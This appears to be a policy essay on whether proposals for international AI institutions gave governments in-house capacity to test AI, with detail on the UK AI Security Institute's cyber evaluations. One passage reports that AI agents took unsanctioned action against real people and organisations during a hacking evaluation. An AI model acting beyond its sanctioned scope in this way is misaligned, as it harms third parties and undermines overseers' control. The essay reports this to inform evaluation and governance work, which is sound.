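# Government In-House Technical Capacity in Designs for International AI Institutions, Before and After 2023

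## What a government needs to test an AI model itself

International AI institutions are the treaties, agencies, expert panels and forums through which states could govern artificial intelligence together. Scholars have proposed them since about 2013. Any such institution needs people who know what an AI system can do, for instance whether it can break into a company's network or help a novice make a chemical weapon. A state can get this knowledge by asking people who already have it, such as professors or the companies that build the systems. It can also hire researchers and give them the computers and access they need to test the model themselves.

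In-house technical capacity means the staff, computing power, tools and model access that let a government body test AI systems itself. Outside expertise is knowledge that a government gets from people it does not employ, such as academics, companies, expert panels or contractors. The UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), a research organisation inside a government department, lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing, and access to leading models before their release. Without access to the models, its researchers would have to rely on the companies' reports.

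Technical experts can be outside advisers, staff of an international body, or staff of a national government. Only national staff count as in-house capacity here. An international agency may employ excellent scientists while most of its member states could not check their findings. The categories depend on who employs a person, not on how much that person knows. For example, Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, is national staff, while Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's best-known AI researchers, is an outside expert who sits on the institute's advisory board.

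### Advice, commissioned tests and tests by a government's own staff

A government that announces it is "assessing" AI may only be taking advice. The British government planned for both advice and testing in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). For advice, it asked Bengio to chair a group of academics who would write a report summarising existing research on advanced AI, with no new material. A minister who reads such a report learns what specialists think of tests that other people chose to run on models available at the time.

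A government that commissions a test gets new evidence on a question it chose. Organisations that do this kind of work include METR, which measures how far AI systems can carry out substantial tasks, and Irregular, which concentrates on cybersecurity, both mentioned in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). But somebody in government still has to write the specification and be able to tell a good test from a bad one. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) recalls that the institute's hacking team commissioned custom challenges before it began adapting public ones, betting that it understood the risks better than the organisers of public competitions. The team bought parts and ran the tests itself. Because in-house staff do this sort of commissioning, it is a poor substitute for having them.

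The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued for in-house testing because most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, with no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. It added that only governments can run tests that touch national security, because those tests need very sensitive knowledge. "Only" seems too strong, since governments routinely share secrets with cleared contractors. The argument supports a narrower claim, that some official must decide what to share and be able to understand the results. The department also kept testing separate from regulation. The institute would not declare any system safe or be responsible for decisions to release one.

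### A hacking test, step by step

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The table below uses the UK institute's hacking tests as an example because the institute has documented them unusually well. It lists the people needed for each step and where a government without them would have to get help.

| Step | People | Where a government without them turns |
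|---|---|---|
| Choose the risk | Cyber specialists, analysts who can read intelligence | The developer's own list of risks, or academics without secret information |
| Build the tasks | Penetration testers, network engineers, experts to time against | Public competitions or a private evaluation firm |
| Obtain the model | Negotiators, and researchers who know what to ask for | The public product |
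| Supply computing power and a secure environment | Infrastructure engineers, security officers | A contractor's machines or the developer's |
| Run and score the test | Machine-learning engineers, statisticians | A contractor or the developer |
| Interpret the result | Scientists who can brief ministers | Advisers who did not see the test |

Staff first trace a path from a skill they can measure, such as writing code, to a harm that would worry a minister, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, calls this risk modelling and warns that it often requires highly sensitive information about who might attack and how. Staff then design the tests around that path. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should read as though an inexperienced person had typed them. The institute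 also aimed to fix in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold, though in 2024 it described this as a long-term ambition.

A government also needs tasks to give the model. The simplest kind is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a vulnerable computer and return a string of text hidden there. Scoring only requires checking whether the string matches. The institute has a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Ghanem acknowledges that the format has weaknesses. Players post solutions to public challenges online. Most challenges use only Linux servers on a flat network, where every machine can see every other, and hardly any include a defender who might notice the intruder.

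His team therefore turned to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems, firewalls and monitoring. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a chain of 32 steps in nine milestones, which ends when the attacker has stolen data from a protected database. The AI Security Institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Such estimates also take labour. The institute timed human experts on over a third of its narrow tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Ghanem thinks good ranges are scarce because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. A ministry that buys a range instead of building one still needs those people's time.

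Even a well-staffed government also needs access to the model. Hurel and colleagues distinguish black-box access (the tester sends queries and sees outputs), grey-box access (the tester also sees some of the internals) and white-box access (the tester sees the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced, along with its training data and documentation). A hacking test can run on black-box access, but developers train their public products to refuse harmful requests, so a failed test may only show that the model refused, not that it lacks the skill. The AI Security Institute asks for a version without that training, the ability to switch safeguards off, a way to train the model further, and regular conversations with the company's engineers. The developer decides whether to provide these unless a law requires it to.

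A government that is short of computing power will tend to conclude that models are less dangerous than they are. Testers measure a model's budget in tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. When the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, in April 2026, it allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, and performance was still rising at that limit. On the narrow suite it allows 2.5 million, to keep results comparable over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what models can do. In July 2026 the institute warned that the most informative tests may be expensive, as the news service MLex reported in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

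The test environment has to keep an unreleased model secret and confine its actions to the test. Unreleased models are commercial secrets, so the AI Security Institute restricts access to named lists of staff and uses code names for companies and individual tests. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a hacking evaluation, and how the institute then began to put in place tighter network controls and live monitoring.

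Institute staff should do most of the work before the test runs, because developers often give access shortly before a release. They design and review the experiments and draft the report's structure in advance. In the scheme the AI Security Institute was piloting in 2024, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. Surprising results lead to another one to two weeks of manual work, and the most worrying ones lead to several weeks of work with human experts. Staff repeat each task, since a model may fail once and succeed on the next try. They also count the steps a model completes on a cyber range, which shows how close a failed attempt came to finishing. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps of a range called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's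 cyber capabilities*. The next best model averaged 16.

The institute took the score of three out of ten to mean that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks once somebody had let it in. It drew no stronger conclusion because the range had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In the same exercise, Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control equipment. The staff who had watched the runs knew that it got stuck on the ordinary office computers and never properly faced the industrial part. Anyone who saw only the table of passes and fails would have concluded that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Within about a month, a newer version of the model had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

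Even a simple test result holds only under certain conditions. The AI Security Institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, given 2.5 million tokens and tasks similar to those in the institute's test suite. A minister is likely to remember only the 16 minutes, so the government needs staff who understand the conditions and can pass the findings on to bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses.

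Test tasks also become too easy as models improve. By May 2026 the strongest models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the narrow suite, so the suite could no longer measure how good they were. If a government buys only one set of tests, the results will soon be out of date, which is a fairly strong argument for permanent staff.

### The bodies that served as models

Most people who design AI institutions start from an existing institution. Siegele, in *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order*, in The Economist's preview of 2024, named three preferred templates: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) collected case studies of all three, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and several financial bodies.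 These institutions differ a good deal in who does the technical work.

The IPCC assesses existing knowledge about climate change and does no new research, according to the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. It relies on outside experts for these assessments. Hundreds of specialists, whom the IPCC does not pay, volunteer as authors, and governments and observer organisations make nominations (IPCC, 2024).

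The IAEA uses its own employees to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The department responsible has about 870 staff, including some 275 inspectors who regularly visit sites, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards* bulletin. The rest include engineers and laboratory specialists, such as the two introduced in the IAEA's *Faces of Safeguards* (2017), a systems engineer and an expert in spectrometry, which identifies materials by the radiation they give off. CERN, which does research rather than inspections, also employs scientists, along with many engineers and technicians who build and run its accelerators. Universities and national institutes employ most of the physicists who use the accelerators.

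The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for civil aviation, had 657 staff at the end of 2023 (UN Evaluation Group, *Institution Background*). Its auditors examine how well its 193 member states oversee aviation, and the states inspect the airlines (ICAO, *Frequently Asked Questions*). In a 2024 letter to governments, *Short-term Secondment of Experts to the USOAP CMA*, ICAO's secretary general wrote that demand for this work exceeded staff capacity and asked states to lend experts while continuing to pay their salaries. The roster then had 113 auditors. For most audit areas, candidates needed at least five years' experience as an inspector with a national or regional aviation authority.

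ICAO relies on national technical staff both to inspect the industry and to audit the inspectors. Many states struggle with inspection. ICAO (2025) put the average score for having qualified technical personnel at about 63%, among the lowest of the elements it audits. An "ICAO for AI" would need something like the UK institute in a large number of countries, whether or not its designers mentioned this need.

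### What would count as evidence

The historical claim is that most designs for international AI institutions before 2023 included little about whether states could test AI systems with their own staff, and that in 2023 government plans began to centre on public bodies that employ researchers and run evaluations themselves.

The best evidence for the first half would be early designs that specify in detail who supplies technical judgement and assign that role to outside experts or an international secretariat. Designs that require states to verify something without saying who would do it would also support it. A pre-2023 proposal for an international institution that gave national governments their own testers would count directly against it. A call for government testing in a purely domestic paper would count for less, since it would show that people were discussing the idea but not that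 the designers of treaties and agencies had adopted it. For the second half, evidence of capacity would be staff, computing power and access to models, since an announcement shows only a plan.

Proposals that never mention national testers are hard to interpret, and there are likely to be many of them. The author may have expected professors to do the work, taken state inspectors for granted (as anyone who borrows from aviation more or less has to), or not considered the matter. The omission is therefore some evidence of inattention, but almost none that the author expected expertise to come from outside government. It means little in a short paper on treaty law, which leaves out staffing of every kind, but is much harder to explain away in a blueprint that specifies the agency's organs, voting rules and budget.

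## Treaty and agency proposals, 2013 to 2022

One of the earliest and most detailed proposals came from Grant Wilson, a law graduate at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies threats to civilisation. His 2013 paper, *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, proposed a single treaty to cover bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. He thought that only bioengineering posed an immediate danger, so many of his worked examples concern viruses and laboratories. He discusses AI mainly as something the treaty should be ready for.

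A body of experts would run the system. Its members would be scientists, lawyers, government officials and people from civil society, with a fair geographical spread. The scientists would need specialist qualifications, and even the officials would need expertise in at least one of the technologies. Wilson's model was the US Environmental Protection Agency, which writes and enforces environmental rules. The experts could require permits, ban a technology, demand reports from industry and punish violators. Only a majority or two-thirds vote of the member states could overrule them. Governments would therefore receive technical knowledge as binding rules, whereas the IPCC provides it in reports.

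The experts would first assess whether the available data gave "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk exceeded the acceptable level. If so, every member state might have to regulate the technology, or prohibit it pending more research. Anyone who wanted to go ahead would have to rebut the concern, so developers would produce much of the evidence. The British government complained about a similar arrangement ten years later. For risks whose probability nobody can estimate, the experts would work out how to prevent the worst case, and states would have to take those steps if the cost was modest. Wilson's example for AI is an approved failsafe in any superintelligent system (one far more intelligent than people) that controls weapons. The failsafe would need testing before approval, but Wilson did not say who would do it.

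Wilson's proposal did include inspections. Laboratories above some threshold of danger would register internationally, give notice of certain activities and open their records to international inspectors. They would also have regular safety inspections, and some would have to install advanced firewalls against theft. These measures covered facilities and records. Wilson described no test of what an AI system can do, though there was little to test in 2013.

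Wilson's treaty would encourage national capacity without quite requiring it. Governments would be financially liable for significant damage if they failed to regulate their laboratories properly, which gives them a reason to hire competent regulators. But Wilson took the regulators' capacity as given when he proposed that each state limit the number of dangerous laboratories to what its regulators could effectively oversee. As one option, he suggested that states set up "science courts" with scientifically literate judges, who could weigh minority opinions that an ordinary court would throw out. These judges would give the state some in-house technical competence, but they would still depend on tests done by others.

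In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, Wilson and Baum (2013) reviewed the UN bodies that might host such a treaty and concluded that a new body was perhaps the best option, with experts and campaign groups closely involved. They also warned that some developing countries lack the resources to administer any more treaties. Their governments are unlikely to be able to afford AI researchers.

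### Three proposals from 2018

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Olivia Erdélyi, then at the University of Siegen, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky, proposed a much looser International Artificial Intelligence Organization. Officials, companies and academics would pool their knowledge there to support policymakers. It would start as an informal body and issue soft law, meaning non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards. Governments would learn about AI by taking part in the discussions and reading the guidance.

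They reached this design by weighing formal against informal institutions on six trade-offs, such as binding commitments against flexibility. They recommended starting informally on all six, mostly because states did not yet agree on enough to sign anything stronger. The paper does not discuss testing AI systems, but one of the trade-offs bears directly on it. They wrote that violations of AI rules would be hard to detect because keeping up with the technology takes technical expertise and capacity that weaker countries in particular probably lack. They expected that states would eventually need strong collective oversight and enforcement, but they did not say who would detect violations.

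They cited the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision as an informal body that works well, but the comparison with AI is awkward. The committee's members are central banks and bank supervisors, which employ their own examiners. A forum of that kind can be informal because its members already know how to examine a bank. In 2018 hardly any government could do the same for an AI system.

When Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) revised the paper two years later, other bodies had taken up AI, and the two thought one of these might do the job instead of a new organisation. Their candidates included a policy observatory at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, and a roundtable that met in Dubai. They also cited a similar proposal by Wendell Wallach and Gary Marchant for national or international "governance coordination committees".

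The revision says more about national governments. Erdélyi and Goldsmith wrote that robust national regimes would ideally complement the global framework, but they set the design of those regimes aside and turned to problems of communication. They complained that governments often made AI policy without properly consulting technical experts, and they wanted more consultation because they thought regulators generally lacked the expertise and resources to manage alone. They had noticed this shortage and preferred outside help as the remedy, which counts somewhat against the idea that early designers simply overlooked national capacity.

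Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy took nearly the opposite approach in the same year. They were concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos 2023), a literature review of 49 proposals, describes their plan for a "global watchdog agency" that would track AGI projects and have legal authority to intercept and halt unlawful ones. Such an agency would need its own technical staff, if only to tell an attempt at AGI from ordinary research. The staff's judgments would affect a state when the agency ordered a laboratory on its territory to stop. Tracking and interception are closer to police work than to model evaluation, although an agency with those powers could presumably demand to test whatever it found. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy also proposed a "Benevolent AGI Treaty", under which a special UN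 agency would oversee the development of AGI as a humanitarian project.

In June 2018 France and Canada announced an international panel on AI, which they at first imagined as a counterpart of the IPCC. It became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), the only one of the eight main designs from these years that governments set up. It aimed to bring together leading experts from many disciplines and sectors to guide the responsible use of AI and help countries share research and good practice. Erdélyi and Goldsmith considered whether GPAI could fill the role of the organisation they had proposed, but in 2020 they still found its structure and specific mandate largely unclear.

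One of GPAI's working groups prepared an early report, *AI & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020), for a summit in Montréal that November. The report included a notice that it gave the personal opinions of the experts who wrote it, and not necessarily the views of their employers, GPAI, the OECD or the member states. Such notices are routine, but a minister who received the report had the judgement of well-qualified individuals, for which no institution had taken responsibility.

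### Panels and inspectorates, 2019 to 2021

In 2019 Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed a combination of several institutions in a submission to the UN's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. Maas and Villalobos describe three of them. An intergovernmental panel would measure, track and forecast progress in AI and its effects. A coordinator would support existing efforts and encourage treaties on neglected issues. A UN AI Research Organization would build AI in the public interest and do some basic research on safer techniques.

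"Measure" could mean that the IPCC-style panel would collect test scores published by others, or that it would run tests itself. The research organisation would be well suited to running tests, because people who build AI systems generally know how to test them, but its main job in the plan was to build useful technology. The panel was to publish a full assessment every three years, with quicker reports on special issues. Three years seemed reasonable in 2019, but by 2026 a test result could go out of date within about a month, as one of the UK institute's findings on Claude Mythos Preview did.

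Nindler's proposal, also from 2019, draws much more purely on nuclear arms control. He proposed an International Enforcement Agency for safe AI research and development, which would carry out a treaty on the subject. His precedents were the IAEA, with its inspection regime, and the body preparing for the treaty banning nuclear tests. Much of the mission statement is the IAEA's, with "artificial intelligence" in place of "atomic energy". The agency would draft safety protocols, and in extreme cases the UN Security Council could authorise force against a state that broke the rules. The agency's own employees would provide the technical knowledge.

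In November 2020, Robert Whitfield proposed a design with both a panel and an inspectorate. Whitfield chaired a working group of the World Federalist Movement, which campaigns for stronger global institutions. In *Engaging with AI Global Governance*, he recalls that the group drafted a statement of aims, noticed that it had no argument or evidence behind it, and wrote a report to supply them. He modelled the design on the UN's climate convention, although he had been a senior executive at Airbus and presumably knew how closely national inspectors watch aircraft.

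Under a framework convention, states first agree on loosely specified obligations and then fill in the detail through later agreements called protocols (Villalobos and Maas, 2024, *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*). In Whitfield's version, a first protocol would contain enforceable rules. An AI Global Authority would carry out inspections, particularly of military AI, and a parliamentary assembly would supervise. An intergovernmental panel, separate from the Authority, would bring in people from outside government and give scientific and technical advice to the convention as a whole.

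*The Pressing Need for Effective, Timely and Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, from One World Trust, the British charity that Whitfield also chairs, describes implementation within individual countries and courts as an open question. The charity's Patrick Sharkey examined whether the lawyer Matthew Scherer's proposal for national AI regulation could work internationally, which suggests that people in Whitfield's circle were thinking about what national bodies would have to do. Governments later agreed, through the Council of Europe in 2024, on a framework convention on AI concerning human rights, democracy and the rule of law, according to One World Trust's *AI Global Governance*.

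Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, published his plan for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in 2021. He too borrowed from the IAEA, including its use of a small board of governors, rather than the annual conference of all members, to supervise the work. His agency would try to prevent autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and AI systems that people could not control or contain. It would write safety standards, share information, warn governments of emergencies and develop a forensic capability to find out who was responsible for a "rogue" system.

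That forensic team is probably the closest that any of the eight designs comes to a staff of AI testers. Its members would have to take a system apart and work out where it came from, which requires many of the same skills as evaluation. They would start work after something had gone wrong, whereas pre-deployment testing is meant to find problems before release. Chesterman was still calling for an international agency in July 2026, in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026).

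An AI agency modeled on the IAEA may require more than its proponents intend. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement obliges each state to keep its own accounts of nuclear material, which the agency's inspectors then verify. A faithful copy for AI would therefore need technical offices in the member states as well as inspectors at headquarters. It would also take time to develop. Sepasspour and Law, two critics cited by Maas and Villalobos, point out that the IAEA opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took the leading role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997.

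### Where the eight designs put technical knowledge

The table sorts the designs by who would hold the technical knowledge. "Silent" means that the authors proposed no testing of AI systems.

| Place for expertise | Design | Who holds the knowledge | How it reaches states | Testing or checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts | Erdélyi and Goldsmith's organisation (2018) | Academics, companies and officials in a forum | Non-binding guidance | Silent |
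| Outside experts | French and Canadian panel, later GPAI (2018 to 2020) | Experts in working groups | Reports and recommendations | Experts assess and advise |
| Outside experts and an international body | Wilson's treaty (2013) | A body of experts with regulatory powers | Binding rules | Inspection of laboratories and records; silent on tests of AI systems |
| Outside experts and an international body | Kemp and colleagues' submission (2019) | A panel, and the staff of a UN research organisation | Assessments every three years, quicker special reports | The panel measures and forecasts progress |
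| Outside experts and an international body | Whitfield's framework convention (2020) | A panel, and inspectors at a global authority | Advice to the convention, enforceable rules | Inspection, particularly of military AI |
| Staff of an international body | Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's watchdog (2018) | The agency | Orders to halt unlawful projects | The agency tracks AGI projects |
| Staff of an international body | Nindler's enforcement agency (2019) | The agency | Safety protocols, with force as a last resort | Inspection on the IAEA's precedent |
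| Staff of an international body | Chesterman's agency (2021) | The agency | Standards, shared information, emergency warnings | Forensic work on "rogue" systems |
| Staff of national governments | None | | | |

Wilson's proposal is hard to classify. Its experts would include academics, as on an advisory panel, but a body that issues permits and punishes violators every day needs permanent staff. Moving it to another row would not change the overall pattern much. Only two of the eight designs, the forum and the GPAI, rely on outside experts alone. The other six give an international body at least some technical work of its own.

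None of the eight designs appears to have made national testing teams a prominent feature. Neither Wilson nor Erdélyi and Goldsmith would have required member states to build such teams, and both papers describe institutions in enough detail to make the omission meaningful. Wilson specified voting rules, the membership of his expert body and even the kind of judge he wanted. The evidence is weaker for the watchdog, the two agencies on the nuclear model, the UN submission and the framework convention. Maas and Villalobos mention no such requirement in their account of these designs, but they give most proposals only a few sentences and could easily have left out a clause about national staffing.

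### The other proposals of the period

Eight designs are a small sample, and the wider literature leans further towards international staff. Maas and Villalobos sorted their 49 proposals, which date from 2023 and earlier, into seven models by what the institution would do. They found proposals for enforcing standards or restrictions especially common, and wrote that a significant part of the literature refers to some sort of "IAEA for AI", so the agencies on the nuclear model are not unusual. At the extreme, Turchin and colleagues discussed a UN-backed control agency that they considered equivalent to a world government for AI.

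The eight also leave out most of the proposals for international laboratories. Philipp Slusallek, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, wanted a "CERN for AI" with open data. Fischer and Wenger suggested a neutral hub that would do basic research, study risks to society and train AI researchers. Daniel Dewey considered a joint international project with a monopoly on hazardous AI development, and admitted that it might be politically impossible. These institutions would bring together people who could test AI systems very well, but their main work would be research or development. A member government might learn a good deal by lending staff who later returned.

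T20, a network of think tanks that advises the G20 group of large economies, also argued for a G20 coordinating committee on AI governance, because of the G20's influence over international policy. In the United States, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed a coalition of democracies to coordinate policy on emerging technologies. The panel idea has lasted best, and the UN now has a scientific panel on AI, which published its preliminary report in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the technology is closing* (2026).

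Two proposals came a little closer to building up national governments' capacity. Jacob Turner proposed an international academy for AI law and regulation to train people to put AI policy into practice. This would build some capacity, but training in regulation would not teach anyone to run a hacking test. Stafford and Trager argued in 2022 that the country leading in AI could offer to share technology with those behind it if they stayed out of a dangerous race. They compared this to the IAEA network through which countries with mature nuclear programmes share knowledge with beginners. Some of the knowledge that the recipient countries gained would surely help with testing, but the purpose of the exchange was to remove the reason to race.

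Maas and Villalobos also listed organisations for capacity-building and training among the types of institution that people rarely proposed for AI. Their examples from other fields include the International Monetary Fund's courses for finance officials. Their list is better evidence of neglect than an omission from any single paper, because they had reviewed the whole literature. In their review, the clearest example of states setting up their own regulators, with an international organisation to certify the results, is a 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues.

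However, the early proposals lacked detail on nearly everything, and national testing was one of many omissions. Maas and Villalobos concluded that most were vague and did not specify the attributes an institution would need. Villalobos and Maas added a year later that very few had discussed how to design a treaty. A writer who had not decided whether the institution would be a treaty body or a club was unlikely to specify the technical staff of each member's ministry.

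Maas and Villalobos distinguished five approaches to governing AI across borders and concentrated on the creation of new international institutions. They placed new domestic bodies, such as an "AI Control Council" or a National Algorithms Safety Board for the United States, under a different approach, in which a country regulates at home and relies on the effects abroad. A proposal for a purely national testing body would therefore not have been among the 49. Their review can show only that designers of international institutions rarely asked for national testers. Some people were asking for them, including Charlotte Stix and, in 2021, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark.

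## Early calls for governments to measure AI themselves

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Department of Commerce laboratory that works on measurement and technical standards, was already testing hundreds of AI systems while scholars were designing treaties and agencies for AI. By the end of 2019 it had been evaluating face recognition software for about two decades, using algorithms that developers supplied voluntarily, according to the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. Between 2017 and September 2022, developers submitted 814 algorithms for checking a person's claimed identity, the trade publication Biometric Update reported.

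In one round of tests, reported in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) looked for differences between demographic groups. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four US government collections: mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings.

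A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold the operator has chosen, the system declares a match. It can match two different people (a false positive) or fail to match two pictures of the same person (a false negative). At a security gate, a false negative usually means someone has to try again, while a false positive may let an impostor in. In a search for visa fraud, a false positive can lead to a false accusation. Operators nearly always use one threshold for everybody, so if an algorithm gives high scores to pairs of strangers from one country, people from that country get more false positives. Grother and colleagues complained that most academic studies compared groups at a fixed false positive rate instead of a fixed threshold, which hid this effect.

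False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On the immigration photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, although several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. False negative rates varied much less, usually by a factor below 3. NIST announced that most of the algorithms showed some difference of this kind. The Security Industry Association instead stressed that the most accurate ones showed "undetectable" differences, which is also fair. The results varied so much that Grother and colleagues refused to average them, and they told anyone running such a system to find out how the algorithm it used behaved.

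Outside academics would have struggled to do this work, mainly because they lacked the photographs. The staff's expertise also mattered. They pointed out that two studies widely cited as evidence of bias in face recognition had tested software that guesses a person's sex, which works differently. Some of the algorithms were prototypes not yet on sale, so in a small way NIST was testing AI before release. But its job was easier than evaluating general-purpose models is today, because every pair of photographs has a right answer, while today's evaluators have to invent tasks that show whether a model can, for example, break into a network. NIST also ran the algorithms as submitted and did not try to explain why they failed.

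### An agency to certify AI

The idea of a government body that would test AI systems of every kind goes back at least to 2016, when Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* outlined an Artificial Intelligence Development Act for the United States. The Act would set up an agency to certify AI systems as safe. Someone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but the makers and sellers would be liable for harm even if they had taken care, and the victim could recover the full amount from any of them.

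A developer seeking certification would first test its system in a closed environment, under rules that might, for example, forbid networked computers. It would then give the agency the complete source code, the test results and any other information relevant to safety. The agency would then conduct "its own in-house testing" and could certify the system for some uses only. This level of access comes close to white-box access, and no other early proposal in this section gave government testers as much.

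Scherer wanted specialists with training or experience in AI to make the decisions, but he saw that the agency might fail to hire them. A regulator needs experts most when a technology is new, and at that stage the few people who understand it can earn more in the private sector. He also doubted that experts on current AI could always judge later systems, or that someone who had spent years on computer vision could assess a language system. He still preferred an agency to the courts, because a litigant with money can find an expert witness to support almost any position, while a crank inside an agency has to contend with better-informed colleagues. He offered the plan to start a conversation. He thought that something stricter might be necessary if AI posed a catastrophic risk, such as the American system for medicines, in which nobody may sell a drug until the regulator has approved it.

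The One World Trust considered this domestic proposal for international use. The charity lists its paper on the question next to a "Baruch Plan for AI", named after the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. One obstacle is that Scherer's agency rewards companies with protection in court, which an international agency could offer only if many countries changed their liability laws. Companies would also have to show their source code to an international staff. It would probably be easier for national agencies to recognise one another's certificates, but then each country, or at least several, would need testers.

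### Whittlestone and Clark's proposal

The fullest argument for in-house capacity before 2023 came in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Whittlestone and Clark argued that companies had put facial recognition, tools for faking video, and biased image and language systems on the market, and that governments had reacted late because they knew too little about these technologies. Governments usually learned about AI by convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark called "too ad-hoc and slow". They accepted that convening experts can be the best approach when little is known or much has just changed, but argued that a government that does not follow the field continuously will often not know when it needs to do so.

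Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments measure AI roughly as they measure inflation or road traffic. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the measurement to detect changes. NIST's report on face recognition was a periodic audit, but they wanted a continuous stream of such results because companies keep updating their products. They also wanted governments to follow AI research through publications and published test scores, and to track who was using large amounts of computing power, which could give early warning of who was about to build a highly capable system.

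Why should governments do this themselves? Whittlestone and Clark expected three benefits:

- The people doing the measuring would work closely with policymakers, so their results would be more likely to answer the questions that policymakers had.
- The public sector would gain people who can analyse advanced technology. They could also advise other departments and improve technical relations with companies and universities.
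- Governments would own tools and data that they could reuse for new questions, which would make them less dependent on third parties.

Whittlestone and Clark accepted that contractors and academics might have deeper technical expertise than officials, and expected them to do a good part of the work. The government would set the objectives and keep the core infrastructure, such as combined datasets and search tools. The scheme could range from more money for teams in existing agencies that already did similar work to an entirely new department.

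They worried that a government might set up a measurement body that no policymakers used. To avoid this, they recommended small pilot projects, each with a clear policy need and identified officials who wanted the results. A government could examine whom AI datasets represent and pay for new data to fill the gaps. It could also hold competitions to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems, record cases in which AI had caused harm, or track which jobs companies were using AI to do. Most of the pilots involve counting and recording. The competitions come closest to testing AI systems, though outsiders would presumably do much of the testing. The most developed case for government capacity therefore began with work very different from that of a staff of evaluators like the UK institute's, although the pilots were meant to lead to more ambitious work.

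Whittlestone and Clark also write in a footnote that governments would analyse what was commercially available and "would not seek to get privileged access to corporate information" beyond what an ordinary customer could expect. In another footnote, they write that governments would test products against existing datasets, because collecting new data might infringe people's privacy. They do allow that companies might share confidential information about emerging threats in matters of national security.

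The limit was reasonable for the products they had in mind. A tester can find out whether a face recognition service works badly for some groups by buying the service. The limit is much less reasonable for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because a customer cannot test such a model before its release or switch off its safeguards. NIST had already gone beyond the limit by accepting prototypes, and companies later promised governments more access than Whittlestone and Clark had asked for. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and stockpiles of hardware. It argues that without such reporting, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew that it existed.

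Whittlestone and Clark also gave governments a modest role in regulation. They expected that governments would mostly not check for themselves whether systems met the AI rules the European Union had just proposed, but wanted them to help define the checks so that companies could not "mark their own work". They predicted that if governments built no capacity, surprises would lead to hurried laws, and the private sector would fund measurement schemes that served its own interests. The British government's complaint in 2023 about companies testing their own systems suggests that they were roughly right about the direction of events.

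### Stix on what an institution can check

A month later Charlotte Stix, then at Eindhoven University of Technology, published *Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021), a guide for people setting up new national or international AI institutions. Stix discussed earlier proposals for international bodies, including the agency Erdélyi and Goldsmith suggested, and asked what such a body would do, which countries would belong to it and what capacity it would have.

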